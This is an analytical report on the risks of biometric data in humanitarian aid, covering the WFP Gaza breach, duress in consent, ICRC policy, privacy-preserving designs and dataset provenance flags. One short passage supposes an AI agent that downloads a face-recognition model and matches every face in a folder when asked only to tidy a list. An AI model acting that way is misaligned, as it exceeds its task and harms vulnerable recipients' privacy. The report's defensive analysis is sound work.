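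The number of people affected is uncertain. More than 2 million people in Gaza had submitted information through the application. If the exposed households averaged three members, the breach would cover 1.8 million people, or most of them.

WFP had asked them not only for names and phone numbers but also for marital status, family members' ID numbers, pregnancies, disabilities, and how often and how recently their household had been displaced, according to Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a joint statement by civil society groups and academics. WFP did not include health or marital status in its description of the exposed data, so it is unclear whether the intruders saw that information.

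The location data may be the most dangerous part. WFP urged families to update their details each time they moved, so a recent entry could show where a displaced family was sheltering. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the exposed data included people's neighbourhoods. A stolen fingerprint template would stay useful for much longer than a location, which goes out of date when a family moves again, or a phone number, which people can change. That longer risk matters in Gaza because WFP had planned to introduce SCOPE fully in the Palestinian territories in 2026.

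WFP told affected people about the breach in a Telegram message on May 31, 17 days after it happened. *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, compared this with a 72-hour standard. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to tell a regulator and requires them to tell people at high risk "without undue delay". It does not bind WFP, but 17 days is still a long time for families who might have wanted to change their phone number or move.

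An anonymous whistleblower told Goldberg and Loy that an independent expert had warned WFP about weaknesses in the application two days before the breach. Headquarters reportedly assured staff in Palestine that it had fixed the problem, and the intruders got in the same day. The whistleblower also said that as of May 31, WFP had not assessed the risks to people in Gaza. WFP said it could not answer specific questions about the timeline. A 2022 audit had found that WFP's Palestine office had not assessed or reduced the risks of collecting personal data because it lacked the technical capacity.

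### Whether people in Gaza had a choice

7amleh argued that people in Gaza had not given their data freely, because "to register was to eat", and that consent under siege is not meaningful. Access Now and its co-signatories likewise said that a starving population had no real choice about using the application, especially when WFP kept urging people to sign up and update their details.

WFP's statements of May 31 and June 2 came before both criticisms and dealt with security rather than whether recipients had a free choice. WFP said it had shut down the platform, contained the intrusion and strengthened its controls. It told recipients that aid would continue through existing systems and that they did not need to update, delete or resubmit their information. It also warned them about people pretending to represent WFP. Access Now quotes WFP as saying it was not aware of any "misuse or exploitation"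 of the data. This is only mildly reassuring because nobody had publicly identified the intruders, and WFP might not learn what they did with a copy.

The charge about consent seems right, but it does not mean WFP should have registered no one, because WFP needed some way to find families and divide scarce food among them. WFP also said the application reduced red tape and helped it reach the neediest households, including those headed by women. Even Access Now insisted that better data protection must not delay aid. It is harder to say whether WFP needed so many details about almost everyone in Gaza in one online system. The agency kept distributing food while the platform was down, which suggests that it could do without the application for a while, though not that it could have done so from the start.

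The breach came during a dispute over Israel's demand that aid organisations hand over their workers' personal details to keep operating in Gaza and the West Bank. Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam refused, according to 7amleh, because they thought giving such data to a party to the conflict would endanger lives. Israel's Supreme Court upheld the requirement on May 20. The demand concerned staff rather than recipients, and nothing shows that Israel was behind the breach. But refusing to hand data to a government does not protect it from being stolen.

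Other aid agencies have had similar breaches. A 2022 attack on the ICRC exposed data on 515,000 people. In December 2026 UNHCR disclosed that intruders had entered its refugee health system and exposed the personal details of 660,000 people in at least 11 countries, including health information on 140,000 of them (Greig, 2026, *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach*). UNHCR did not mention biometrics among the exposed data.

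### When the holder changes

In Afghanistan, the Taliban displaced the government that held many of the records. In Gaza, intruders gained access to records that WFP still held, and in Sana'a the Houthis took UN equipment that may have contained data on recipients. Even if everyone in those records had freely consented to the collection of their data, they would not have consented to these events.

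The UNDP employee may have been right that the payroll data belonged to the Afghan state and therefore passed to the Taliban. But control of the data doesn't establish what a policeman agreed to when he joined the force. He agreed to a check on his wages, and the Taliban could use the same record to hunt him down.

Even if Afghans knew that someone might steal their records, enrolling did not give the thief permission to use them, just as leaving a bicycle in a rough neighbourhood does not make it free to take. The officer who called himself a farmer clearly knew the risk and enrolled anyway, but his false answer is good evidence that he did not want the Taliban to have his details.

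The same reasoning applies to holders with better intentions. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the Pentagon for not giving agencies such as the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security easy enough access to its biometric data. Wider access might help catch a terrorist, or confirm that an Afghan who applies for a visa worked for US forces. The visa applicant would probably welcome that check, but officials cannot infer her agreement from a scan she gave years earlier to get a job on a base, and they can simply ask her.

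An agency can promise to use a record carefully, but it cannot control how a thief or the next government will use it. It has more control over what it collects. The police payroll that UNDP created in 2007 held policemen's names, ranks, bank details and the names of their fathers and grandfathers, but no biometrics. If the Taliban had captured only that system, they could still have used it to trace a policeman's family, but not to identify him by his fingerprint at a checkpoint.

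## Preventing double claims without a central biometric database

To stop double claims, an agency needs a yes or no on whether a person has already registered and whether her household has already collected this month's ration. Staff handing out food also need to know how much the recipient is due, but not her name, her fingerprints or when she last came. A central biometric database usually holds all of this for everyone, which is far more than the task requires and makes the database a more attractive target for theft.

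### The ICRC's rule against databases

In early 2018, as interest in biometrics grew within the ICRC, its directorate asked for a study of the risks and a single policy for the whole organisation. Hayes and Marelli (2023), in *Reflecting on the International Committee of the Red Cross's Biometric Policy*, describe the reasoning that followed. Some uses were easy to justify, such as tracing missing people, which is part of the ICRC's mandate, and identifying the dead, which sometimes requires DNA. Aid distribution was harder to justify because the ICRC had long managed it without biometrics and wanted them mainly for efficiency. The ICRC concluded that its interest in efficiency did not outweigh the risks of a biometric database.

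The ICRC's biometrics policy (2019) allows it to give recipients a card holding their own biometric template, but not to keep a database of those templates. A recipient who changes her mind can destroy the card, and the ICRC has no templates to hand over if a government demands them.

Before using biometrics, ICRC staff must establish that they could not achieve their purpose without them. They must also assess the risks, including whether the ICRC or its partners could resist a government's demand for the data. The ICRC may give a government biometric data only to protect someone's vital interests and to help the government meet a humanitarian obligation. Even then, the person must normally know about the transfer and not object.

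As an exception, the ICRC may temporarily take over another organisation's biometric system if that organisation can no longer run it, so that people keep receiving aid. The ICRC then has six months to assess the system and propose how to bring it into line with the policy. This is sensible in an emergency, but in the meantime the ICRC could be running the kind of database that it refuses to build.

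The card also has a practical drawback. Without a database, the ICRC cannot check whether someone has registered twice, as Swissinfo's *Biometrics in humanitarian action* points out. Swissinfo attributes the ICRC's restriction mainly to a lack of technology that would protect biometrics in every use. ICRC staff have since helped to develop or test three designs meant to fill parts of this gap.

### A card that proves a claim without a name

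In the design by Wang and colleagues, a registration station run by the ICRC or a trusted local partner decides whether a family qualifies, usually with help from village elders. It writes the family's ration and a cancellation number onto a smart card. The card then generates a secret key that the station never sees. Other members of the household can have cards with the same key, so a sick mother can send her son to collect the ration.

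When someone collects food, the card combines the household's secret key *k* with the number of the current distribution round, *ε*, to compute a tag:

$$\tau = \mathrm{PRF}_k(\varepsilon)$$

PRF stands for pseudorandom function, a calculation whose result looks random to anyone without the key. Every card in the family produces the same tag in March, so the distribution station can refuse a second claim that month. In April the tag is different, and the station cannot tell that the two tags came from the same family.

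The station sees the tag, the size of the ration and a digital signature showing that the card is genuine. An auditor sees even less. For each claim, the card locks the ration *m* into a commitment, using a random number *r* and two fixed public values, *g* and *h*:

$$C = g^m h^r$$

Multiplying commitments adds up the rations inside them. If three families are due 5, 5 and 3 bags of rice, the product contains *g* to the power 13. The station gives the auditor the total and the sum of the random numbers, and the auditor can confirm that the total is 13 without learning which family was due three. The auditor then compares the total with the warehouse records. This would expose a station that gave food to people without valid cards, but not one that gave a family four bags instead of five and sold the fifth.

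Wang and colleagues assume that recipients may try to cheat, and that distribution stations, auditors and other recipients may try to spy on them. They also assume that the registration station can be trusted with the personal details it needs to judge who qualifies. Under these assumptions, they prove that a distribution station cannot tell apart two families with the same ration. A family with an unusual ration, such as the only household of fourteen, could still stand out.

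The prototype card took about 0.8 seconds to process a claim, plus the time needed to check a list of cancelled cards. With 512 households on the list, a claim took less than five seconds in total and needed no internet connection. The checking time grows with the list, so 5,000 cancellations would add about half a minute to every claim.

If a family loses a card, the registration station adds the household's cancellation number to the list and issues new cards. These have a new secret key and produce a new tag, so staff would need some way to stop a family from collecting with the old card and again with its replacement in the same month. Distribution sites must also either exchange their tags, by USB stick if necessary, or assign each family to one site.

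It would be more serious if someone broke into a card's chip. All the cards carry the same signing key, so a thief who extracted it could forge claims to food, though the key would not reveal other families' details. A smartphone version avoids the shared key by using more complex cryptography, but a phone's wireless signals may let others track its owner.

None of this requires biometrics. An agency that worries about people selling or losing their cards can store a fingerprint template on each card and have the card itself compare it with the holder's finger. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, technology cannot detect whether a recipient is acting willingly. An armed man can still make her collect food and then take it from her outside.

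### Checking for duplicates with Janus

The card design assumes that each family registers only once. Janus, by EdalatNejad and colleagues, is meant to ensure this. It divides the work between a registration station in the field and a second office, called the biometric provider, which could be the ICRC's headquarters in Switzerland. The station scans a newcomer, and the two offices run a joint calculation. The station learns only whether she has registered before, and the provider doesn't learn the result.

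The team built three versions. The first splits each template into two shares. Suppose a template begins 1011. The station picks a random string, say 0110, and keeps it. It sends the provider 1101, which has a 1 wherever the template and the random string differ. Neither share reveals anything about the template by itself, but anyone with both can recover 1011. The second version stores encrypted templates at the station, which can measure how similar they are to a new scan without decrypting them. The provider holds the key. The third keeps the templates in a sealed part of the station's processor, which runs a search only if the provider has signed the request.

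| How Janus protects the templates | People already registered | Scans per person | Computing time per check | Data exchanged per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into shares | 1,000 | 4 fingers | 52 seconds | 2.36 GiB |
| Encrypted | 8,000 | 4 fingers | 4.4 seconds | 155 MiB |
| Encrypted | 8,000 | 2 irises | 40 seconds | 56 MiB |
| Sealed processor | 8,000 | Not specified | Under 0.05 seconds | Under 1 KiB |

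EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend encryption for large programmes. The computing time is acceptable, but the amount of data could be a problem in a camp. At 10 megabits per second, transferring the 155 MiB needed for each newcomer would take more than two minutes. The sealed processor is much faster, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware.

The team tested Janus on random numbers instead of real people's biometrics, so it calculated the accuracy the system would need but did not measure its actual accuracy. One scan per person would produce too many false matches, so Janus can require four fingers to match. Even if each finger has a false match rate as high as 1 in 100, all four will falsely match only once in 100 million comparisons, provided the errors are independent. A newcomer to a programme of 10,000 people then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being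 mistaken for someone already registered.

This rule makes cheating easier, because a person who wants to enrol twice has to spoil the scan of only one of the four fingers. Staff could reject poor scans, but they would also turn away people whose fingertips are worn from manual work.

Janus is safe only if nobody controls both offices, because anyone who did could join the shares or decrypt the templates. The offices can refresh their shares or keys regularly, so that a thief who copies one office's records in January and the other's in June cannot combine them. The ICRC is well placed to keep the offices independent of each other, since its headquarters and field branches have separate computer systems and legal protection against demands for data. It would be much easier to make a small charity with both offices in one country hand over its data.

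The design also assumes that both offices follow the procedure. The registration station handles each newcomer's original fingerprints before it splits or encrypts them, and must delete the originals. A spy there could copy the prints of everyone who enrolled from then on, but not of people already enrolled.

Scrambled templates on the ICRC's own machines are still biometric data, so the ICRC would probably have to amend its 2019 policy before using Janus. The policy allows for this by requiring a review at least every three years, partly so that the ICRC can adopt better privacy technology.

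### Scrambling templates with PolyProtect

Janus needs a connection to another office, which many aid workers do not have. In *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that would work offline on a cheap phone. The team came from the ICRC, the Idiap Research Institute and Simprints, which builds biometric systems for aid and health programmes. They chose an existing method called PolyProtect. Because one device stores everything, with no second office involved, they assumed the worst case, in which an attacker steals the device and obtains all its software and secrets.

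A neural network first turns a face into a list of 512 numbers, *v*. PolyProtect gives each person a secret set of coefficients, *c*, and exponents, *e*. It then replaces each group of *m* numbers with a single number, and neighbouring groups share *o* numbers, called the overlap. The *i*-th number in the protected template is

$$p_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j \, v_{(i-1)(m-o)+j}^{\,e_j}$$

Take a tiny template, (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3), with groups of three and an overlap of one. Let the person's coefficients be (2, −3, 10) and her exponents (2, 1, 3). The first group is 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and the second is −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3:

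$$p_1 = 2(0.5)^2 - 3(0.2) + 10(-0.1)^3 = -0.11$$

$$p_2 = 2(-0.1)^2 - 3(0.4) + 10(0.3)^3 = -0.91$$

The phone stores only (−0.11, −0.91). A thief who also has the coefficients and exponents has two equations with five unknowns, and many templates would fit them. A larger overlap improves accuracy by keeping more information about the face, but it also gives the thief more equations.

The study used groups of seven and tested the method on faces from Ethiopia. The table shows how often the system ranked the right person first in a search, and how often an attack recovered a template close enough to pass as the original at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

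| Overlap | Numbers stored | Right person ranked first | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 512 | 98.1% | Not applicable |
| 0 | 74 | 93.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 170 | 96.5% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 254 | 97.4% | 34.6% |
| 6 | 506 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

An overlap of 4 looks like the best compromise. An overlap of 6 gives almost no protection, because the thief has 506 equations for 512 unknowns. Even the low figures come from an attack that used one standard equation solver, and a better attack might recover more. The attack also worked better when the thief had several protected versions of the same face.

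In verification tests at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, PolyProtect with an overlap of 4 recognised 95.7 percent of genuine users, compared with 94.3 percent for the unprotected system. The improvement came from each person's secret numbers, which help to tell people apart. PolyProtect's recognition rate fell to 92 percent when impostors had stolen those numbers.

The fingerprint results are much weaker. Without protection, the system had an error rate of 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. PolyProtect reduced this to between 6 and 7 percent, but it returned to about 40 percent when the impostor knew the secret numbers. The system was therefore telling people apart almost entirely by their secret numbers rather than their fingerprints. The team used a ready-made fingerprint model without adapting it to prints collected in the field, so a better model might do well.

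These tests also leave the main question about deduplication open. They measured how often the system could find someone already enrolled, in a group of about 470 people. An agency registering refugees also needs to know how often the system would mistake a newcomer for someone else, in a much larger group.

A more basic weakness is that a thief with the phone and its secrets can also use them to search for people. The phone searches by applying every enrolled person's secret numbers to the new face and comparing the results, and the thief can do the same at a checkpoint or with photographs from a national identity database. PolyProtect makes it hard to recover the original template, but it would have done little to stop the kind of search the former Afghan commander described.

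### Where the test data came from

Stragapede and colleagues needed real biometrics to measure accuracy. They used two face images from each of 942 people in an ongoing project in Ethiopia. Women and girls made up 57 percent of this group. The average age was about 24, and ages varied enough that the group probably included many children. The fingerprints came from 119 people in a project in Ghana. Trained staff collected most of the images outdoors, using low-end smartphones for faces and dedicated scanners, often dusty, for fingerprints.

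The team released its code but kept both datasets private because of its privacy agreements with participants. This limits the risk to participants, but the team does not explain what the agreements said about testing algorithms, or whether people could decline without losing a service. It describes the participants as cooperative, though people can cooperate without being free to refuse. Participation may have been entirely voluntary, but the published description does not include enough detail to tell.

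EdalatNejad and colleagues avoided this problem by using random data, so they could not measure accuracy. Someone has to test a protective system on real people before a camp relies on it. Volunteers who do not depend on aid could provide some of that evidence, although their hands and faces may differ from those of aid recipients, and the scanning conditions may differ from those in a camp.

### What an armed group would find

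A hypothetical camp has 10,000 people in 2,000 households and distributes food once a month. After a year, an armed group seizes the office and forces the staff to give up their passwords.

| What the group wants to know | Central biometric database | Templates on recipients' cards |
|---|---|---|
| Who registered | Names and photographs of all 10,000 people | Names on the household list, if staff kept it in the office |
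| Who a stranger at a checkpoint is | A finger scan can search every record | The office has nothing to compare with her finger |
| When a family collected food | A dated log for each family | About 24,000 tags that name nobody |
| Whether the same people appear in other databases | Up to 100,000 fingerprints to search with | No fingerprints |

The card design would deny the group its most powerful tool, the ability to identify people who hide their names. But it could still expose the names themselves, because the registration station must link each household to its cancellation number to replace lost cards. If the group is hunting an ethnic minority, a list of names may be enough. The ICRC could keep the list in another country, but replacing a card would then require a network connection.

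The cards create a different danger. If a woman carries one through a checkpoint, it is evidence that she receives aid, and the guards could force her to put her finger on a reader to prove that the card is hers. But to build a biometric database, they would have to take thousands of cards and break into each chip.

If the camp also used Janus, the group would find encrypted or split templates. It could scan people and learn whether each had registered, but only until the provider stopped answering. If the provider took six hours to stop and the group scanned one person a minute, it could check 360 people. With the central database, the group could keep searching for decades.

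### Refusing and still getting aid

All three designs make enrolment less dangerous, but none makes it voluntary. A mother who must put her fingerprint on a card to feed her children has less to fear if the office is seized than one who must put it in a database, but she is under as much duress.

The ICRC's policy forbids staff to make biometrics a condition of service. If a recipient objects, staff must provide the service without them, and she does not have to give legitimate grounds, as she would under UNHCR's rules. This right helps only people who know about it, as the interviews in Jordan showed. Staff must tell recipients that they have rights over their data, but they have to explain those rights only if asked. A recipient could therefore hear the full required explanation without learning that she may refuse biometrics and still receive aid.

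Someone who refuses to give biometrics has to register in another way, and each alternative has a weakness. Paper lists become slow beyond a few hundred names, according to Wang and colleagues, and paper vouchers are easy to forge. Phone numbers are easy to obtain in bulk and make it easy to link databases. Comparing names, birthplaces and family details can catch some duplicates, but the agency then has to store those details. Government ID numbers work well where everyone has one. EdalatNejad and colleagues cite an article on the aid response in Ukraine as an example of agencies relying on them.

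Agencies deliver aid on a large scale without biometrics. The ICRC told Wang and colleagues that most aid distribution still used paper, and some of its programmes serve more than 300,000 households a year. WFP also ran its 2024 pilot in northern Yemen without biometrics. These examples show that biometrics are often unnecessary, which Woodruff and colleagues list as a separate risk factor. However, individuals may still be unable to refuse where a biometric system is already running.

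Letting people refuse would probably add few double claims. Suppose 500 of the camp's 10,000 residents decline to give a fingerprint, and one in ten of them uses the alternative to claim twice. The agency would hand out 50 extra rations, or 0.5 percent of the total. If many more people began to cheat this way, staff could register those who decline by visiting them at home, as the ICRC does in some programmes.

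## How coerced records reach AI systems and how to flag them

An agency may know how many people declined biometrics and still got aid, but a laboratory or company that later receives the records usually doesn't. It gets faces, fingerprints or templates, perhaps with a short description, and has to work out what happened at registration.

There is good evidence that coerced records have reached AI systems by some routes, and none for others.

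| Route | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Testing face recognition on detainees and visa applicants | Strong that it happens, but weaker that the visa applicants were under duress |
| Testing on biometrics from aid and health projects | Strong that it happens, but unclear whether people could refuse |
| Training matching software on aid recipients' biometrics | Plausible, but no public case |
| UNHCR sending biometrics to the United States for matching | Strong |
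| Analytics platforms | Strong for data about food deliveries, none for biometrics |
| Staff giving files to a general AI assistant or agent | Plausible, but no public case involving biometrics |

### Photographs of detainees and visa applicants

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms submitted by companies around the world, using photographs that the developers do not see. According to Privacy SOS, a 2019 NIST study tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from law enforcement agencies and the State Department, and included an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots.

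One of the test sets consists of visa photographs of roughly 100,000 people from more than 100 countries, including children (NIST, 2017). Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reports that Nikki Stevens, Jacqueline Wernimont and Os Keyes traced the sources of NIST's images through public documents and freedom of information requests. They found that NIST's tests used photographs of exploited children and of visa applicants from Mexico and elsewhere, without their consent.

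A photograph taken without consent was not necessarily taken under duress. A tourist who dislikes the photograph requirement for a visa can holiday somewhere else, but someone who needs a visa to escape danger may have no other way out. The visa set could easily include photographs of both kinds of applicant. The case for duress is much stronger for mugshots, because people under arrest generally cannot refuse to be photographed.

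NIST also offered some mugshots to outside researchers. Its Special Database 18 held 3,248 photographs of 1,573 people, 175 of them minors, and NIST maintained it for decades until a journalist asked about it, according to Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18* (2023). The database was apparently meant to help software tell a mugshot from a passport photograph. But The Markup's *Special Database 18* (2023) found that one group of researchers had used it to try to infer "criminal tendency" from faces. The publisher later retracted their study because they had not sought approval from their ethics committee.

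The MegaFace case suggests that a developer, even a large company, could use coerced data without knowing it. Google, Amazon, SenseTime and others used MegaFace, a database of faces that included many children, to test or train face recognition. According to Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns*, companies that had downloaded it said they had not known what they were getting into. MegaFace is not itself an example of coerced data, since it came from photographs that people had posted online.

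### Biometrics from aid and health projects

Tests of PolyProtect on faces from Ethiopia and fingerprints from Ghana show that biometrics from field projects reach research laboratories. Stragapede and colleagues used ready-made models and did not train them further on these images, but they used half of the people's images to set the match threshold for their simulated attacks. This is a mild form of tuning, because the images affected a setting in the experiment but not the model.

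There is no public evidence that a supplier has trained a model on aid recipients' biometrics, but developers have a clear reason to do so. The ready-made fingerprint model did badly on the prints from Ghana, and training it on similar prints would be an obvious way to improve it. A supplier that already runs an agency's matching software would be well placed to do this. The training might even help recipients, since fewer of them would go home without food because of a failed scan.

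### UNHCR and the resettlement countries

The 2019 agreement between UNHCR and the US Department of Homeland Security is the clearest case of refugees' biometrics entering another organisation's matching system. UNHCR sends the department the biometrics of people it refers for resettlement, and the department can check them against IDENT, its central biometric database. The check helps the department confirm that the person who boards a plane is the person UNHCR interviewed. It can also reveal that a refugee has used another name or applied for a US visa before.

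Many refugees would probably agree to this check, since they want to be resettled. But a family in danger can't easily refuse a condition of resettlement, and it may have given its fingerprints years earlier to get food. The United States suspended most refugee admissions in January 2025, which left people whose biometrics the department already held with little prospect of going there.

The department's software compares a refugee's fingerprints with other people's, which can be done without changing the model. The agreement is therefore strong evidence that an automated system uses coerced records, but not that anyone has trained a model on them.

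There is much less public evidence about biometric transfers to other resettlement countries. According to the Pulitzer Center, UNHCR can give governments, WFP and the UN's migration agency access to records in its case management system, proGres v4. This does not establish which governments have access or whether it includes biometrics, which UNHCR keeps in a separate system.

### WFP and Palantir

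WFP's partnership with Palantir has attracted more criticism than any other route, although no public evidence shows that it involves biometrics. Palantir is an American data analysis company whose customers include the US military and immigration authorities. WFP began a pilot with it in 2017. In 2019 the two organizations announced a five-year partnership worth $45 million, according to Domaining Africa's *New UN deal with data mining firm Palantir raises privacy concerns*.

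WFP's DOTS platform runs on Palantir's Foundry software and combines data from many of the agency's systems. WFP said in 2019 that it wanted to save money on its supply chain and improve cash payments and nutrition. DOTS has since become central to the agency. *DOTS Service Manager, CST II*, a WFP job notice, places it at the centre of the technology division's data systems.

In August 2026, the news outlets France 24 and PassBlue reported on a leaked WFP audit from August 2025, according to Tech for Bad's petition against the partnership, *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026). The auditors rated problems with privacy and risk management "high priority". The Global Digital Justice Forum's open letter *Drop Palantir* (2026) quotes them as finding that WFP had not "adequately addressed" privacy concerns about DOTS and had no "clearly defined exit strategy".

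WFP appears to have renewed the contract anyway. The open letter says WFP renewed it for five years in July 2026. But *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) reported on August 10 that WFP was still preparing to renew. In October, campaigners promoting the letter wrote in one place that WFP had renewed and in another that it had "reportedly" done so.

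WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) gives a milder account of an audit of the agency's data platforms, possibly the leaked one. The auditors gave the platforms the second-best of four ratings, but wanted WFP to improve its governance of DOTS, assess the privacy risks of SCOPE, and finish its guidance on which uses of personal data count as high-risk.

WFP says DOTS holds no personal data about recipients. Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs its food security analysis, told a UN committee that "there's no beneficiary information transiting through that software". Tech for Bad points out that WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the main applications in the SCOPE ecosystem, where it is used for "data reconciliation". Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* says the platform holds data on partners, suppliers and transporters, and on recipients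 "in aggregate form".

These accounts may be compatible. If WFP sends 1,000 rations to a site and SCOPE records 940 collections, DOTS needs only those two totals to show that 60 rations are unaccounted for. But if WFP reconciled the figures household by household, DOTS would need an identifier for each household. WFP could resolve the question by publishing a list of the data fields that pass from SCOPE to DOTS.

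Totals can also identify people. If a distribution site records three rations for nursing mothers, anyone who knows the village can probably name the three women. Privacy International's *Palantir and the UN’s World Food Programme are partnering* warned in 2019 that people would be easy to re-identify from WFP's data even without their names. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019) raised the same risk for merged datasets and asked who would own any models that came out of the work.

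According to the Global Digital Justice Forum's letter, a legal audit in 2020 reportedly found contract language that let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement". That wording could cover anything from fixing software faults to training commercial products. It is still unclear whether Palantir trained a model under this clause. If it did, the evidence suggests that it used data on food deliveries, not fingerprints.

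### Files given to an assistant

An aid worker might upload a messy list of recipients to an AI chatbot and ask it to find the duplicates. Tech Policy Press' *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sectors’ AI Governance Crisis* reports that smaller organisations often rely on free or cheap AI tools with weaker privacy protection. It also mentions a department where nearly 900 employees had used ChatGPT in late 2023 without training or ethical guidance. Someone has very likely uploaded recipients' personal details this way, but there is no public case involving biometrics.

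An AI agent that can open files and run code could match faces without special equipment. The face recognition model that Stragapede and colleagues tested is under 7 megabytes, about the size of a couple of phone photographs. An agent could download such a model and compare every face in a folder, even if the user had only asked it to tidy up the registration list.

### How to tell that people could not refuse

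A fingerprint looks the same whether a woman volunteered it or was afraid of losing her ration, and so does the template that software computes from it. Developers could train a classifier to recognise dusty prints or photographs taken outside tents, but it would detect poverty and difficult working conditions, which also affect people who volunteered.

A consent field is weak evidence of a free choice because it can be marked "yes" even when nobody asked the person, as UNHCR's registration in Bangladesh shows. The most useful evidence is therefore the data's provenance, meaning the record of who collected the data, from whom, why and under what conditions.

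The most important question is whether aid depended on enrolling. A written notice that people will lose food unless they enrol is very strong evidence of duress. Without such a notice, a reviewer should ask whether people had another way to register and how many used it. If 10,000 people enrolled and none used the alternative, it is more likely that staff never told them about it than that all of them were happy to give their fingerprints.

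The reviewer should also find out who collected the data, since people may find it harder to refuse a soldier than a nurse. This can be difficult to establish. WFP, for example, had 977 partner organisations handling recipients' data, and its headquarters could see little of what they did (WFP, 2023). The language of the explanation or receipt also matters, because people cannot make an informed choice from something they can't read.

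The last two questions are whether people could withdraw and who received copies. A right to deletion means more if the agency can show that it has deleted records on request and told everyone who had a copy. Many agencies would struggle to show this. In 2019, WFP auditors found that WFP had no complete and accurate list of the third parties it dealt with. A later audit found progress but still no full system for managing the risks.

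Files often arrive without documentation, but their column names may still indicate where they came from. A table with columns for ration card number, household size, distribution site and left thumbprint almost certainly came from an aid programme. That origin is a good reason for a developer or an AI assistant to ask how the data was collected before going further, although it does not prove duress.

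### Existing provenance tools

Developers already have several ways to record where data came from. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (first circulated in 2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the ones that accompany electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected the data and what it is suitable for. The paper's questions cover whether people knew about the collection, consented to it and could revoke their consent.

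These are good questions, but someone could answer all of them in a datasheet for a camp registry without revealing that refusal meant going hungry. The datasheet includes a question about whether people consented, but none about what would have happened if they had said no.

Newer standards make provenance easier for computers to read, but they have much the same gap. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards in 2024 that include a field for the location of consent documents. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, has optional fields for how people collected the data and whether it includes sensitive personal information. C2PA, a standard for photographs and video, can show which device took a picture and how someone edited it, but not whether the person in it was free to refuse.

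Lineage tools record what happens to data afterwards. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), can record that one file derives from another and which person or program was responsible. OpenLineage records which job read which dataset and what it produced. Users can add their own fields to both, so either could carry a warning about duress, but neither has a field for one by default.

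The Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a W3C community group maintains, is probably the closest existing set of labels for coerced records. It has terms for people who cannot opt out of a process or withdraw from it. A developer could attach these terms to a dataset today, but would still need to add what people stood to lose, since being unable to opt out of a newsletter is very different from being unable to opt out of a food register.

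Better forms will not help if people leave them blank. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 percent of them. A dataset's creator usually knows its licence, but it is much harder to establish whether refugees could refuse an iris scan, and the organisation with the best information may not want to publish it. WFP's auditors found in 2025 that data protection practices varied widely between the country offices they examined, and the agency removed its regional data protection leads in a restructuring that year.

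### A sample flag

A useful flag would show later users what is known about the conditions under which the data was collected and how reliable that information is. The example below is for an invented dataset of faces and fingerprints from 12,000 people in a refugee camp.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Was aid conditional on enrolling? | Yes. A notice at the camp said families without a scan would lose food |
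| Was there an alternative? | Yes in the written policy, but no record that anyone used it |
| Who collected the data? | A charity working for an aid agency, with police at the entrance |
| In what language? | Staff explained in the local language, but the form was in English |
| Could people withdraw? | Unknown |
| Who received copies? | The host government and one university. The list may be incomplete |
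| What is the evidence? | The notice, the blank form and 14 interviews |
| What does the flag cover? | All 12,000 records, and any template, dataset or model made from them |
| Has anyone reviewed it? | Not yet |

The flag needs to distinguish "unknown" from "no". If staff treated missing information as proof that there was no duress, the worst-documented datasets would look the safest. Treating it as proof of duress would lead them to flag many harmless datasets.

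It should also keep facts apart from judgements. Another reviewer can check a fact such as "A notice said families would lose food", but people may disagree about the judgement "coerced", as philosophers do in their arguments over offers and threats.

### Where the flag gets lost

Suppose the university combines the 12,000 camp records with 88,000 from paid volunteers to train a face recognition model. The flag is in a text file in the camp data's folder. The program that combines the datasets reads only the images and their labels, so the new dataset of 100,000 people has no flag.

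Flagging the whole combined dataset would be safe, but the flag would be wrong for 88 percent of the people. A better method is to give every record a source number that links to the flag. This can still fail when someone removes duplicates. If a man appears in both sources and the program keeps only his volunteer record, his connection to the camp is lost, even though his camp photograph may have helped to build the dataset. The program should keep both source numbers.

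Next, the university turns each face into a template of 512 numbers. The output may be a table of numbers with no field for the source. A digital fingerprint of the original image file would not help to trace a template, because the template is a new file with different contents. The university needs to store a source number beside each template, or use a lineage tool that records which program made each file and from which images.

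The flag is hardest to preserve in training. The model trains on the camp photographs mixed with the volunteers', and its internal numbers, or weights, change a little after each batch. The small model that Stragapede and colleagues used has about 1.8 million weights, and none of them corresponds to a particular person, so no one could flag only some of them.

Developers can keep the flag only in the documentation for the whole model, in a note such as "12 percent of the people in the training data came from a flagged source." That note is easy to lose too. Another developer can download the weights without it, train them further on new faces, and publish the result under a new name. Users of the new model would have no way to learn about the camp.

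Two fairly cheap measures would prevent many of these losses. Software could block any merge or conversion that drops a dataset's source numbers, and websites that host models could require a list of training sources. Neither would stop someone from removing the flag on purpose, but most losses probably happen because nobody designed the software to keep it.

### How often a flag would be right

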